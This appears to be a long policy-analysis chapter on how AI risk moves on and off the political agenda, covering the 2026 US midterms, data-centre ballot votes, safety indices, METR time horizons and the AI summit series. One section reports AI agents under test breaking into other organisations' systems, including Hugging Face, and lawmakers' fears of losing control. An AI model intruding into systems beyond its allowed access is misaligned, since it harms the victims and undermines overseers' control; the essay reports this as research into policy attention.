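In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute released a third well-known letter, the Statement on Superintelligence. Its signatories called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, so the demand had support from people with very different politics.

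The statement referred to the companies' stated aim of building superintelligence. Unlike the pause letter, it did not come soon after a product that had astonished the public, and there is little sign that it moved AI up the agenda in Congress. About six weeks later, reporters asked Hakeem Jeffries, the leader of the House Democrats, about a new Republican attempt to block state AI laws. Common Dreams' *Majority of Democrats, Independents Want Leaders to Fight GOP Attacks* reports his reply that the matter "hasn't been brought to the leadership level yet". In Jones and Baumgartner's terms, AI was still a subject for specialists and had not reached the few people who decide what the whole legislature works on.

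Early in 2026, the polling firm Blue Rose Research (2026) found that AI ranked 29th in importance among 39 issues, although it had risen more than any other issue over the previous year. Any peak the statement itself caused was small and came on top of a slower rise that was already under way.

### The incidents and pauses of 2026

The next trigger came suddenly in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic disclosed that its own models had entered other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused some training for two weeks, and in September it paused more work on its most capable models after another incident.

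Also in September, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published an open appeal, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and seeking cooperation between countries. Some people who agreed with him were still disappointed. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), a newsletter published just before the vote, quotes the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo complaining that Amodei apparently would not slow down unless others did. Later in September, Amodei and five other technology executives signed a voluntary safety accord with President Trump.

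These break-ins fit Birkland's definition of a focusing event, unlike the release of ChatGPT. The victims were named, the companies had to explain themselves in public, and several of the break-ins happened within months of one another. *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (LaCasse, 2026) describes lawmakers of both parties floating proposals in September as concern grew that developers could lose control of their models. The pauses may have added to the effect, because it is hard to accuse a company of scaremongering when it stops its own profitable work.

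The incidents were only part of the cause. AI had been gaining importance before July, and local anger about data centres was growing separately. In June, Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) credited the industry's election spending with making AI more visible to voters. By early December, about five months after the first break-in, the surge had continued and Congress was still dealing with the subject.

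### Measuring AI's place in the midterms

The American midterm elections in November 2026 produced an unusual number of measurements of how much voters cared about AI. The results seem to conflict at first because the polls asked different questions. In *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), Pew Research Center had voters rate sixteen issues one at a time. Boudreau (2026), in *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical*, used a survey by the progressive polling group Navigator Research to report how many people named AI as a priority for the president and Congress. Hashim, Irwin and Ford collected polls in which voters had to choose a single issue. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation*, cite an exit poll that asked about AI and data centres together.

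| What pollsters asked | Result | Where reported |
|---|---|---|
| Were AI and data centres a factor in your vote for Congress? | 56% said a crucial or major factor | Hiscott and Hendrycks |
| Is AI very important to your vote? | 44% said yes, against 84% for the economy | Pew Research Center |
| What should the president and Congress prioritise? | 16% named AI | Boudreau |
| What is the most important problem facing the country? | 3% chose AI | Hashim and colleagues |
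| Which issue matters most in deciding your vote? | Less than 0.5% named AI or data centres, against 22% for the economy | Hashim and colleagues |

The share falls as the questions move from whether people are concerned about AI to how much the issue matters to them compared with others. Even in the exit poll, more voters gave the same answer about corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that is sceptical of AI regulation, points out that AI came last in several of the exit polls and tenth out of eleven issues in a Gallup survey. Answers also differed by party. MeriTalk, a technology news site, gives the exit poll figure as 65 per cent of Democrats and 39 per cent of Republicans.

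Boudreau's September figure of 16 per cent was more than double the share in December 2025. Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 66 per cent of respondents wanted more regulation in October, up 6 points since December.

People's general opinion of AI was less steady. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026), 42 per cent of respondents to the September survey viewed AI favourably and 51 per cent unfavourably, compared with 46 and 45 per cent in October. Sampling error may explain some of the recovery, but a measure that can change this much in a month is a poor guide to whether the summer's incidents left a lasting impression. Demand for rules seems steadier, since many of the people who had warmed to AI evidently still wanted more regulation.

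### What the votes on data centres show

In several states, residents also voted directly on data centres, the large computer facilities that run AI and other online services. Counts of these local votes differ. The morning after the election, Hashim (2026) reported more than 30 successful restrictions in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. A day later, Merchant (2026) counted 41 measures in *A generative election*, all but one of which went against data centres. By 10 November, Hiscott and Hendrycks had counted 44 successes in 45 completed votes across ten states.

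Late results probably explain most of the difference between the counts, because each later count is higher. One early news report also counted localities instead of measures. In both of the fuller counts, data centres won only once. But the Cato Institute notes that 21 of the successful measures, nearly half, were in Ohio. The successful measures also ranged from outright bans to rules on zoning and approval. The results are good evidence that people who get to vote on a nearby data centre usually want to restrict it, but weaker evidence about the country as a whole.

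Unlike a slow AI problem, a proposed data centre has a specific location, a named company that wants to build it, and a planning meeting whose date residents can look up. It is a local issue in a way that global warming never seemed to be. Democratic candidates have taken up the issue, with 659 campaign advertisements mentioning data centres in the 2026 cycle and none between 2020 and 2024, according to ynet, which draws on an investigation by Politico.

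### What people were worried about

ynet attributes the success of the safety campaigners to translation. They turned an abstract fear of extinction into lost jobs, children's safety online and noisy buildings that use a great deal of electricity. This is partly right, but the larger danger did not disappear from view. In Boston 25 News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, a report on an AP-NORC poll in September, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. About as many said the same of protecting workers. One campaign advertisement in Montana even featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

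Slow problems got less attention, although some got it in a narrower form. Concern about jobs overlaps with the first step of gradual disempowerment, in which employers need fewer people. There is also public concern about concentration of power. In a December 2025 poll for the campaign group Demand Progress, 81 per cent of Democrats and independents and 74 per cent of Republicans agreed that large technology companies have too much influence over AI policy. The group chose the wording, and such a statement is easy to agree with, so the true level of concern may be lower.

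Company reports show a similar pattern. In 2025, 27.4 per cent mentioned AI as a competitive risk and 25.7 per cent as a cybersecurity risk. Fewer mentioned reliance on outside suppliers (12.2 per cent), the closest category to dependence on AI, or effects on the workforce (8.5 per cent), though each was up from 0.3 per cent in 2020.

None of the poll questions above was about whether institutions are losing the ability to work without AI. A voter concerned about the ministry's loss of caseworkers could have expressed this only as a view on jobs or human control. The remedies also differ. A moratorium on data centres might slow AI down somewhat if construction did not move abroad, but it would not keep trained caseworkers at the ministry.

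### Whether 2026 broke the cycle

An optimist could argue that attention to AI no longer follows Downs's cycle. Interest returned within two years of the turn to competitiveness, and some measures of it never fell. Attention to AI may be rising in steps, as coverage of sustainable development did. Downs also expected interest to fade when a problem hurts only a minority, but AI is entering most workplaces, and new systems and incidents keep appearing. Hashim and colleagues expect AI to matter more by the next election for roughly these reasons.

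Alternatively, 2026 may have been the cycle's second stage, alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm. Dramatic events set off much of the alarm, as Downs would predict, and enthusiasm was easy to find after the Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Representative Yassamin Ansari wanted a pause on advanced AI development at the top of her party's agenda for its first day in charge. Hashim expected Congress to pass a strong bill in the first few months of 2027 that would require the most powerful models to be tested and approved, though he acknowledged that Trump might refuse to sign it.

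A month later, on 4 December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that several bills and drafts were in circulation, but there was no consensus on which ideas should become law. Lawmakers were considering federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation, mandatory incident reporting and a "kill switch" for AI systems. Senator Bernie Sanders had proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence. Lawmakers had not agreed on whether a federal law should override state laws, or whether the Senate needs a new committee for AI as a whole.

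Public pressure also has limits. The Associated Press' *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran*, an October poll, found that about four in ten registered voters wanted new AI laws to be a high priority for Congress, while eight in ten wanted the cost of living to be one. After the election, Trump said he was "100% in favor" of superintelligence, and Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto.

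The evidence better supports the second-stage reading for the fear of losing control of AI. That fear rose with the incidents, and Americans have not yet had to give up anything significant to reduce it, such as quick access to tools that many use every week. It could fade if a year passes without another break-in, or if Congress passes a modest law on incident reporting and people conclude that the problem is under control, as many Americans did after the test ban treaty of 1963. Concern about jobs and data centres may last longer because people will keep seeing layoffs and construction sites.

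Polls from 2027 and 2028 will help settle the matter. If Congress passes a first law and the share of Americans who name AI as a priority is still near 16 per cent a year later, the optimists will have a strong case. If the share has dropped back below 8 per cent, Downs will look right again. Neither result would show whether anyone in Congress had found time for the slower problems. Espionage is a serious subject and far more exciting than the skills of caseworkers, and in the week of the Associated Press report, two hearings dealt with suspected Chinese espionage directed at the chief executive of Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips.

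## How recurring reports and indicators bring an issue back

A scheduled publication can give a congressional committee a reason to turn to a slow AI problem after a week spent on espionage, when it would otherwise have no particular reason to. If an institute publishes figures on dependence on AI every March, a reporter can plan an article for that month and a campaigner can ask for a hearing in April, without waiting for an accident.

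Suppose the ministry that handed its benefit claims to an AI system published the results of a yearly staff test, and caseworkers caught 85 of 100 planted errors last year and 78 this year. A journalist would have something new to report, even though the loss of skill is as gradual as before. A civil servant drafting a briefing could cite an official figure instead of a campaigner's opinion. The test would also keep the few people who design it, run it and answer questions about it talking to each other about the problem in years when nobody else is interested.

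Some experiments suggest that even a brief reminder can make a threat seem more serious. CU Boulder's *Waning attention to climate change amid pandemic could have lasting effects* describes a series of them with 100 students and a national sample of 100 adults. Researchers flashed pictures of twelve environmental hazards on a screen and steered participants' attention towards some of them, for example by asking them to press a key whenever a wildfire appeared. Participants later rated those hazards as more severe and more frightening, and were more likely to pick them when choosing one to write to Congress about. The senior researcher, Leaf Van Boven, concluded that people who want to raise an issue need to be persistent more than loud. The effect may be weaker for published reports, because the participants had agreed to look at the screen and a busy official may never open a report.

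### One report from request to law

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) reviews climate research for the world's governments. Its 2018 special report on global warming of 1.5°C was written in response to a request and led to a law.

At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5°C and invited the IPCC to report in 2018 on what that would involve. The report assessed the published research, and government delegates approved its summary line by line in October 2018. It drew headlines around the world, many of them about its finding that global carbon dioxide emissions would have to fall by about 45 per cent from their 2010 level by 2030, and reach net zero around 2050, to keep warming to 1.5°C.

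Many campaigners and journalists shortened this to "twelve years left". That was a misreading, because 2030 was an interim milestone and climate damage increases with every fraction of a degree. But the phrase was very effective because it gave a slow problem a date.

A week after publication, the British government asked its official climate advisers what the report meant for the national target. They recommended net zero emissions by 2050 in May 2019, and the new target became law in June, replacing one of an 80 per cent cut. The process took three and a half years, and less than nine months of that came after publication.

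The report was one of several causes. School strikes and street protests filled the months before the law, and an outgoing prime minister was willing to act. The report's part is unusually easy to trace, however, because the government's request referred to it and the advisers used its findings. Governments had also requested the report, and Britain had advisers whose job was to apply the findings. An institute that publishes a report nobody requested still has to find governments that want the findings and advisers who will apply them.

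### The climate assessments and the Doomsday Clock

The IPCC publishes full assessments much less often. It has completed six since 1990, usually about six or seven years apart. It releases each one in parts, which spreads out the news. The major parts of the sixth came out in August 2021, February 2022, April 2022 and March 2023. But a date fixed in advance can coincide with bigger news. The February 2022 release, on the effects of climate change, came four days after Russia invaded Ukraine.

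A scheduled event can do much to raise public attention, but the gain can disappear within a year. Within days of Greta Thunberg's speech at a United Nations climate summit in September 2019, web searches for "climate change" reached levels not seen in years, according to CU Boulder. The summit was one of several causes of the peak, along with mass school strikes. By the following summer, during the pandemic, searches about environmental issues had fallen to new lows. The share of Americans who named climate change as the country's most important problem dropped from 5 per cent in December to 2 per cent. More UN climate meetings and reports were certain to follow, but having them on the calendar could not sustain public interest in between.

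The Doomsday Clock is a much simpler reminder. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and University of Chicago scientists founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and two years later the magazine introduced a clock on which midnight stands for catastrophe. Its Science and Security Board now sets the hands each year after consulting sponsors who include eight Nobel laureates. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) announced the latest setting on 27 January. The University of Chicago's *Doomsday Clock ticks down to 85 seconds to midnight in 2026* (2026) notes that the hands moved forward by four seconds, to the closest they have ever been to midnight.

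Besides nuclear weapons, the board cited record carbon dioxide levels, the possible creation of "mirror" bacteria, the military use of AI, AI's capacity to spread misinformation, and President Trump's decision to revoke an earlier order on AI safety. A nuclear warning has thus become a yearly occasion for journalists to write about AI. But the board has no formula for setting the clock, so readers cannot tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI or what a government would have to do to move the clock back by one.

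The Clock is famous, but there is little sign that it changes policy. The *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* itself complained that major powers had become more aggressive instead of heeding the previous year's warning, though nobody knows what leaders would have done without the Clock. The 1960s are more informative, because the Clock was already well established and did not prevent American concern about nuclear weapons from collapsing. In 1963, after the test ban treaty, the *Bulletin* moved the hands back from seven to twelve minutes before midnight. The move may have been justified, but it also supported the impression that the problem was being solved.

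### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report* is the closest AI equivalent of an IPCC assessment. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, asked for a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI. The British government commissioned the report, according to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it. The first edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Because AI changes quickly, the team also published two short updates in between. The second update, in November 2025, covered safeguards and risk management. It found that the number of AI companies with risk management frameworks had more than doubled that year, but that nobody could be sure how well they worked, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International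 AI Safety Report released*.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they prepared the second edition. More than thirty writers reviewed existing research, and outside specialists commented on early drafts. A combined draft then went to a panel of experts nominated by over thirty countries and international organisations, and to senior academics, campaign groups and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. Governments could comment through their nominees, but the writers decided the final text. This is quicker than the IPCC's line-by-line approval and gives diplomats less opportunity to weaken the wording. But no government has endorsed the findings, so ministers can more easily ignore them. The writers also make no policy recommendations.

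One of their findings is easy to compare from year to year. AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from tasks of less than ten minutes a year earlier. Much of the rest is harder to express as a number. A German news report on the release, heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, led with the conclusion that existing safety practices were inadequate.

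Several governments use the report in small ways. British and Indian ministers wrote forewords to the second edition, and the British minister promised to showcase it at that month's AI summit in New Delhi. The Australian Department of Industry's *Second key update* (2025) reproduces the November update and names Australia's representative on the expert panel, a research director at the national science agency. Australian officials who need to know about AI risk can therefore read the update on the department's website and know whom to contact. This is useful, but it falls well short of what happened under the British climate law, when a government changed a target after reading a report.

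The series also brings together people who might otherwise work separately. Kasirzadeh, who described accumulative risk, and Raymond Douglas, who helped write the first paper on gradual disempowerment, worked on the second edition with specialists in cyberattacks and biological weapons. Perhaps partly for that reason, the edition has chapters on the labour market and on risks to human autonomy. But a series can drop subjects too. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects, but Bengio and colleagues left them out of the second edition to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems and avoid repeating the work of a new UN scientific panel.

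### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, takes a blunter approach by grading AI companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published twice a year, reached its fourth edition in July. The Institute's staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, such as how a company tests for dangerous capabilities and how it protects whistleblowers. Seven outside experts then grade each company in each area, and the Institute averages their grades.

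The format suits reporters. *It's 'kind of jarring'* (Kulp, 2025) introduced the previous edition as a report card that companies would not want to stick on the fridge. The Institute keeps most of the indicators the same so readers can follow changes between editions. Among the eight companies graded before, OpenAI, Z.ai, xAI and DeepSeek received lower grades in the summer edition, Meta received a higher one, and the other three stayed the same. Anthropic came first with a C+. No company did better than a D+ on existential safety, which covers plans for keeping control of extremely capable systems.

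A small difference in score can change a grade. On the Institute's scale, a C+ starts at 2.3 points, and OpenAI averaged 2.28. If all seven reviewers count equally and one had marked OpenAI one step higher throughout, such as C+ instead of C, its average would have risen by about 0.04 and it would have kept its C+. Larger gaps, such as the one between Anthropic at 2.66 and the French company Mistral at 0.33, are more reliable.

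The choice of indicators also affects companies' scores. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports Mistral's objection that the method penalises companies that release their models for others to adapt. It also notes that several reviewers are prominent voices on the dangers of advanced AI. Two of the ten indicators for information sharing reward companies for taking part in the Institute's own projects, by answering its survey and endorsing the 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The Index therefore partly measures how far companies agree with its publisher.

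The best evidence of the Index's influence concerns companies rather than lawmakers. The Institute's chair, Max Tegmark, told Axios that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five companies took part for the first time in the winter edition. Five did so again in the summer. Tegmark took this as a sign that they care, though a simpler explanation is that they wanted better grades. The same summer edition found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause if their systems became too dangerous. Low grades had not prevented this, but the Index documented the changes in one place, and they became the main point of the news coverage.

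### METR's time horizons

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, publishes what is probably the best-known number in the field, the 50 per cent time horizon. This is how long skilled people take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. To estimate it, METR's researchers timed people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and then had AI models attempt the same tasks. METR publishes estimates as it tests new models rather than on a fixed schedule.

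To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. It can be written like this:

odds of success = (h ÷ t)^b

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the model's horizon, and b describes how quickly the model gets worse as tasks get longer. Suppose h is 60 minutes and b is 1. On a one-hour task the odds of success are even, so the model succeeds half the time. On a 15-minute task the odds are 4 to 1, a success rate of 80 per cent, and on a four-hour task they are 1 to 4, a success rate of 20 per cent. Someone who needed the model to succeed four times out of five could give it only tasks of 15 minutes or less, even though its horizon is an hour.

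Figures for the same period can therefore differ widely. At the beginning of 2026, METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 50 minutes, according to AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), an interview with one of the measure's developers. Bengio and colleagues' figure, published a few weeks later, was half an hour. The two most likely differ because Bengio and colleagues wrote about tasks AI could complete reliably, a much higher standard than METR's, which is success half the time.

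In a note published by METR (2026), one of the researchers who developed the measure tried to correct such misunderstandings. Horizons had grown roughly sixfold in nine months, doubling about every three and a half months, compared with about every seven months since 2019. But he wrote that many readers overstated the precision of the estimates and drew conclusions that the evidence did not fully support. A five-hour horizon refers to tasks that would take a person five hours. Readers often mistake it for the time a model can work alone, but the model may finish such tasks much faster. The tasks are also tidier than most office work. "Twelve years left" spread in much the same way, because people tend to leave out the conditions when they repeat a memorable number.

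Measurements like METR's have nonetheless reached governments. In findings prepared for a meeting of governments in Geneva in July 2026, the UN's scientific panel reported that the complexity of the tasks AI can handle was doubling every four to seven months, according to Infostart's *Egyre több a megtévesztő magatartású AI, miközben küszöbön a nagy ugrás* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Delegates who had never used a programming assistant could see from this figure that a rule written for this year's systems might soon be out of date.

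### Slow harms without a series

METR measures what AI can do, and the Future of Life Institute grades what companies do about it. Bengio and colleagues also cover the effects on society, but mostly by reviewing scattered studies. None of the three publishes a regular figure for how much skill institutions are losing or how much influence people still have over them. Susan Leavy, a senior adviser on the second edition of Bengio and colleagues' report, said "we don't really understand the effects and the risks" of the work and social contact that people now hand over to AI (Centre for Digital Policy, *2026 International AI Safety Report*, 2026).

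Some slow problems are closer to having a useful number than others:

- **Jobs.** Governments already publish employment figures every month or quarter. The difficulty is to tell how much of a change is due to AI.
- **Concentration of power.** The UN panel's report gives the United States 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China 15 per cent, according to The Standard's *UN report sees enormous potential benefits and big risks from AI*. The panel plans a fuller report in 2027, which could update these shares. But this is a comparison of countries. If one American company bought all its American rivals, the 75 per cent would not change.
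- **Personal dependence on AI.** Anthropic could repeat the analysis of Claude conversations, but the series would cover only one company's users, and that company would decide whether to go on publishing.
- **Loss of skill in institutions.** The ministry's planted-error test, or something like it, would have to be repeated in many offices before anyone could speak of a national trend.

Limited access probably explains much of these gaps. METR can test many models without government permission, and the Institute's staff can read a company's published policies even if the company ignores their survey. But an outside researcher can't put false drafts into a ministry's workload unless its officials agree.

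Until somebody measures these harms regularly, the existing data series may also tilt discussion toward the issues they cover. A committee that receives new figures on AI's capabilities every few months but nothing on caseworkers' skills will find it easier to hold a hearing on capabilities. A researcher could correct this with even a modest measure, such as the share of benefit offices that can still process claims for a week without AI, if the same people collected it in the same way every year.

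### How the AI summits changed their subject

A recurring meeting can bring an issue back much as a recurring report does. Governments have to send someone, officials have to write a briefing, and journalists have a date to plan coverage around. The AI summits that began at Bletchley Park have continued through changes of government and a sharp change of mood, but their subject has shifted somewhat.

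| Summit | Title | Main emphasis |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | Severe risks from the most capable models |
| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | Safety, including voluntary commitments by companies |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | Investment and economic opportunity, with a statement on ethical and inclusive AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | Access to AI, growth, skills and development |
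| Geneva, June 2027 (planned) | Geneva AI Summit | Prosperity, and trustworthy and safe use |

Between Bletchley and Paris, the emphasis shifted from AI's risks towards its opportunities, though Bletchley had addressed both. The UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023) opens with AI's "enormous global opportunities", but the countries there also warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm", a phrase the UK government quoted in its announcement. In Paris, governments and companies announced hundreds of billions in investments, and Kraus notes that the United States and Britain refused to sign the closing statement. The Week's *88 countries, organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) groups Paris with the earlier meetings that emphasised risk, but the investments and speeches fit Kraus's account better.

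The New Delhi declaration, which the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026) gives in full, does not contain the words "safety" or "risk". It has seven themes, including energy efficiency, science and the spread of AI to poorer countries, and it uses the word "voluntary" ten times. The embassy lists 89 countries and organisations that endorsed it, including China and Russia, and Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives a later count of 91. The United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris, also endorsed it, and it surely helped that the text committed them to so little.

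The change was not all bad for work on slow problems. The New Delhi text calls for wider access to AI resources, which bears on the concentration of power, and for training workers and public officials. A campaigner could use either to raise the loss of skill in government. She would have to argue against the document's emphasis, however, because it treats training as a way to spread AI faster and doesn't mention keeping the ability to work without it. The summit was also the first in the series held in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*), and many of the countries that joined had good reasons to care more about getting AI than about restraining it.

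Some work that began at the AI safety summits has continued even though later summits shifted their focus. The *International AI Safety Report*, which governments requested at Bletchley, was ready for the New Delhi summit, whose declaration left safety out. The Future of Life Institute still checks whether companies have signed the safety commitments from Seoul. Both efforts have their own staff and schedules, so they do not depend on each host's priorities. A pledge without such support can lapse quietly. At the Munich Security Conference in 2024, leading AI companies promised to protect that year's elections from misuse of their products. The promise expired in December, and Kraus found no effort to replace it at the 2025 conference, although AI was still a major topic.

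The next summit will be in Geneva on 21 and 22 June 2027, alongside the UN's yearly AI for Good meeting, according to NDTV's *Geneva To Host Global AI Summit In June 2027, Switzerland Unveils Agenda*. Its motto is "Bridging Innovation and Trust", and Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* reports a budget of about six million Swiss francs. The stated priorities again include safety, grouped with trustworthiness and responsibility as a single priority. The gap between summits has also grown, from about six months between Bletchley and Seoul to nine before Paris, twelve before New Delhi and sixteen before Geneva.

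## How campaigns keep politicians engaged, and how opponents respond

In sixteen months, a minister can lose her post and the officials who wrote her summit briefing can move to other departments. Much of an advocate's work between scheduled events is explaining the problem to new ministers and officials, and keeping a proposal ready for a politician to use at short notice.

### Keeping a proposal ready

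Kingdon's *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) is the standard account of this work. He drew on 247 interviews with people involved in health and transport policy in Washington, and argued that three things develop more or less separately. Officials start to worry about some problems and stop worrying about others. Specialists work out proposals, often years before anyone asks for them. Elections, new appointments and changes in the national mood alter what politicians are willing to do. A pressing problem or a political change can open a policy window.

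Kingdon used the term "policy entrepreneurs" for people who spend time, money and reputation on a proposal in the hope that a window will open. They start early because officials under pressure choose from what is already available. In quiet years they give speeches, publish papers and get friendly legislators to introduce bills that will not pass, which Kingdon called "softening up". By the time a window opens, the idea is familiar and specialists have dealt with the most obvious objections. Policy entrepreneurs may also offer the same proposal as a solution to different problems. Supporters of federal money for urban public transport first presented it as a cure for traffic jams, later as a way to cut pollution, and during the energy crisis as a way to save fuel.

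If the ministry's AI system broke down and the minister needed a solution by Friday, the supplier would be ready to offer a backup system. A campaigner who wants the ministry to keep trained caseworkers can compete only if she already has a draft rule and a cost estimate, and a few officials have already seen both.

Whittlestone, who works at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives similar advice for AI in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, written after the 2025 Paris summit shifted focus away from safety. Advocates can try to raise interest with better arguments. They can take the level of interest as given and look for measures that reduce AI risks while serving something the government already wants. Or they can prepare for interest to return, for instance by drawing up blueprints for regulation that has no chance of passing now. She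 would like the field as a whole to do all three at once.

She warns that the overlap in her second approach has to be genuine, because advocates should not pass off a safety measure as something else. A yearly drill in which one benefits office works without AI would meet that condition. It would prepare the ministry for a cyberattack, which already worries governments, and show whether staff could still do the job.

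Whittlestone thought an AI incident might revive interest, and the break-ins of summer 2026 did. But by December Congress had several bills and drafts before it and had not agreed on which to pass. Having a proposal ready is therefore only part of the preparation, because if many groups bring different proposals, interest may fade while legislators compare them.

Kingdon's account is better for explaining past laws than for predicting new ones, because people can always say afterward that the window was open if a bill passed and never really open if it failed. The advice to keep a draft bill ready still holds, since keeping one takes little effort and nobody can write a good one in a week.

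### Creating the event

Advocates can sometimes draw attention to a problem without waiting for an accident. In 2000 the environmentalist Larry Bohlen suspected that StarLink, a genetically modified maize, had got into ordinary food. American regulators had approved it only for animal feed, because of fears that one of its proteins might cause allergic reactions. *Attention Cycles and Frames in the Plant Biotechnology Debate* (Nisbet and Huge, 2006) describes how Bohlen used money from a coalition of campaign groups to have a laboratory test Taco Bell taco shells. The laboratory found StarLink in them. He then searched a newspaper database for a reporter who might be receptive, and chose Marc Kaufman of the *Washington Post*.

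Kaufman checked the claim with government scientists and published on 18 September. Four days later Kraft recalled the shells nationwide. Other companies recalled millions of boxes of similar products. Aventis, which had developed StarLink, dismissed senior managers of its crop division and faced estimated losses of $100 million. For the price of a laboratory test, Bohlen had created a sudden, visible event that drew attention to a risk campaigners had raised since the early 1980s with little success.

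He had hoped it would make officials reconsider how they regulated modified crops, but Nisbet and Huge found only incremental changes in regulation, and polls showed little effect on public concern. They also found that coverage of plant biotechnology in the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* reached a record 155 articles in 2000, eight of them on a front page. That year the two papers published 774 articles about Elián González, a Cuban boy at the centre of a custody dispute, and more than a thousand about the presidential election.

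This was partly bad luck, because the story broke during a very close election campaign and then competed with the disputed count in Florida. Nisbet and Huge put more weight on where officials made the decisions. Since 1986, specialist agencies had handled modified crops under rules that covered a narrow range of short-term risks to health and the environment. Industry and scientists had good access to those agencies. Most of the reporters on the story came from the business and science desks, and they wrote about recalls, markets and regulatory procedure. Even after reports that the Environmental Protection Agency had known of contamination as early as 1997, the two papers did not treat it as a political scandal.

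A test like Bohlen's would suit some slow AI problems, because outsiders can run it without permission. A claimants' charity could find 100 people whose claims the ministry's system had refused, ask them to share their papers, and have retired caseworkers decide the claims again. If the caseworkers found 20 wrongful refusals, newspapers would have victims to name. The charity would still have to say what change it wanted and put that demand to legislators. Otherwise the ministry would compensate the 20 people and carry on as before.

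### What one contact can do

In *How the News Media Activate Public Expression and Influence National Agendas*, King, Schneer and White (2017) report 35 experiments on the effect of news coverage. They spent nearly five years persuading 48 mostly small American news outlets to take part. For each experiment, they picked a policy area, such as immigration or climate, and two to five outlets agreed to publish stories on one subject within it. The researchers then chose two consecutive weeks in which they expected similar news, and randomly picked one of them for publication.

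On the first day, the stories raised Twitter posts across the whole policy area by 19.4 per cent. Over the week they led to about 13,166 extra posts, or 62.7 per cent of an average day's volume and roughly a tenth of the week's. That is a large effect for about three articles in small publications, and it was similar among Democrats and Republicans. It had fallen to about zero by the sixth day, which is consistent with the hashtag measurements. King and colleagues mostly chose quiet weeks and counted posts rather than hearings or bills, so the experiment shows that a few cooperating editors can start a conversation, but it did not test whether politicians act on it.

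Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) measured action directly in experiments with 2,150 Brazilian municipalities, reported in *How Research Affects Policy*. Mayors were willing to pay to learn the results of evaluation studies, and changed their beliefs when they heard them. In a second experiment, the researchers told randomly chosen mayors about evidence that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes. This made their municipalities 10 percentage points more likely to send such letters.

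Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer got a very different result in *The Limits of Lobbying*. They ran four field experiments in two American state legislatures, randomly assigning which legislators advocates would lobby. The lobbying had no detectable effect on what the legislators did.

The difference most likely comes from what the advocates asked for. A mayor can send cheap reminder letters on her own authority, and hardly anyone campaigns against them. A state legislator has to take a side on a bill that other people are also lobbying about, often with his party watching. This is only an interpretation, since the experiments took place in different countries and political systems. If it is right, a campaigner with time for one meeting would probably do better to propose the planted-error test to the manager of a benefits office, who could run it next month, than to propose a national law to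 a legislator.

The evidence on the effect of a single contact about AI risk is much weaker. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed people before and after a book talk at Harvard in March 2026. Soares, who gave the talk, runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and argues in the book that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Among the 89 people who answered both surveys, the average estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject beforehand, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. None of the ten self-described experts raised theirs.

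The study had no comparison group, and its audience had chosen to attend. The second survey took place at the event itself, so nobody knows what the participants thought a month later. The one useful hint for advocates is that newcomers to the subject changed their views most, and legislatures have many such newcomers.

### What repetition adds

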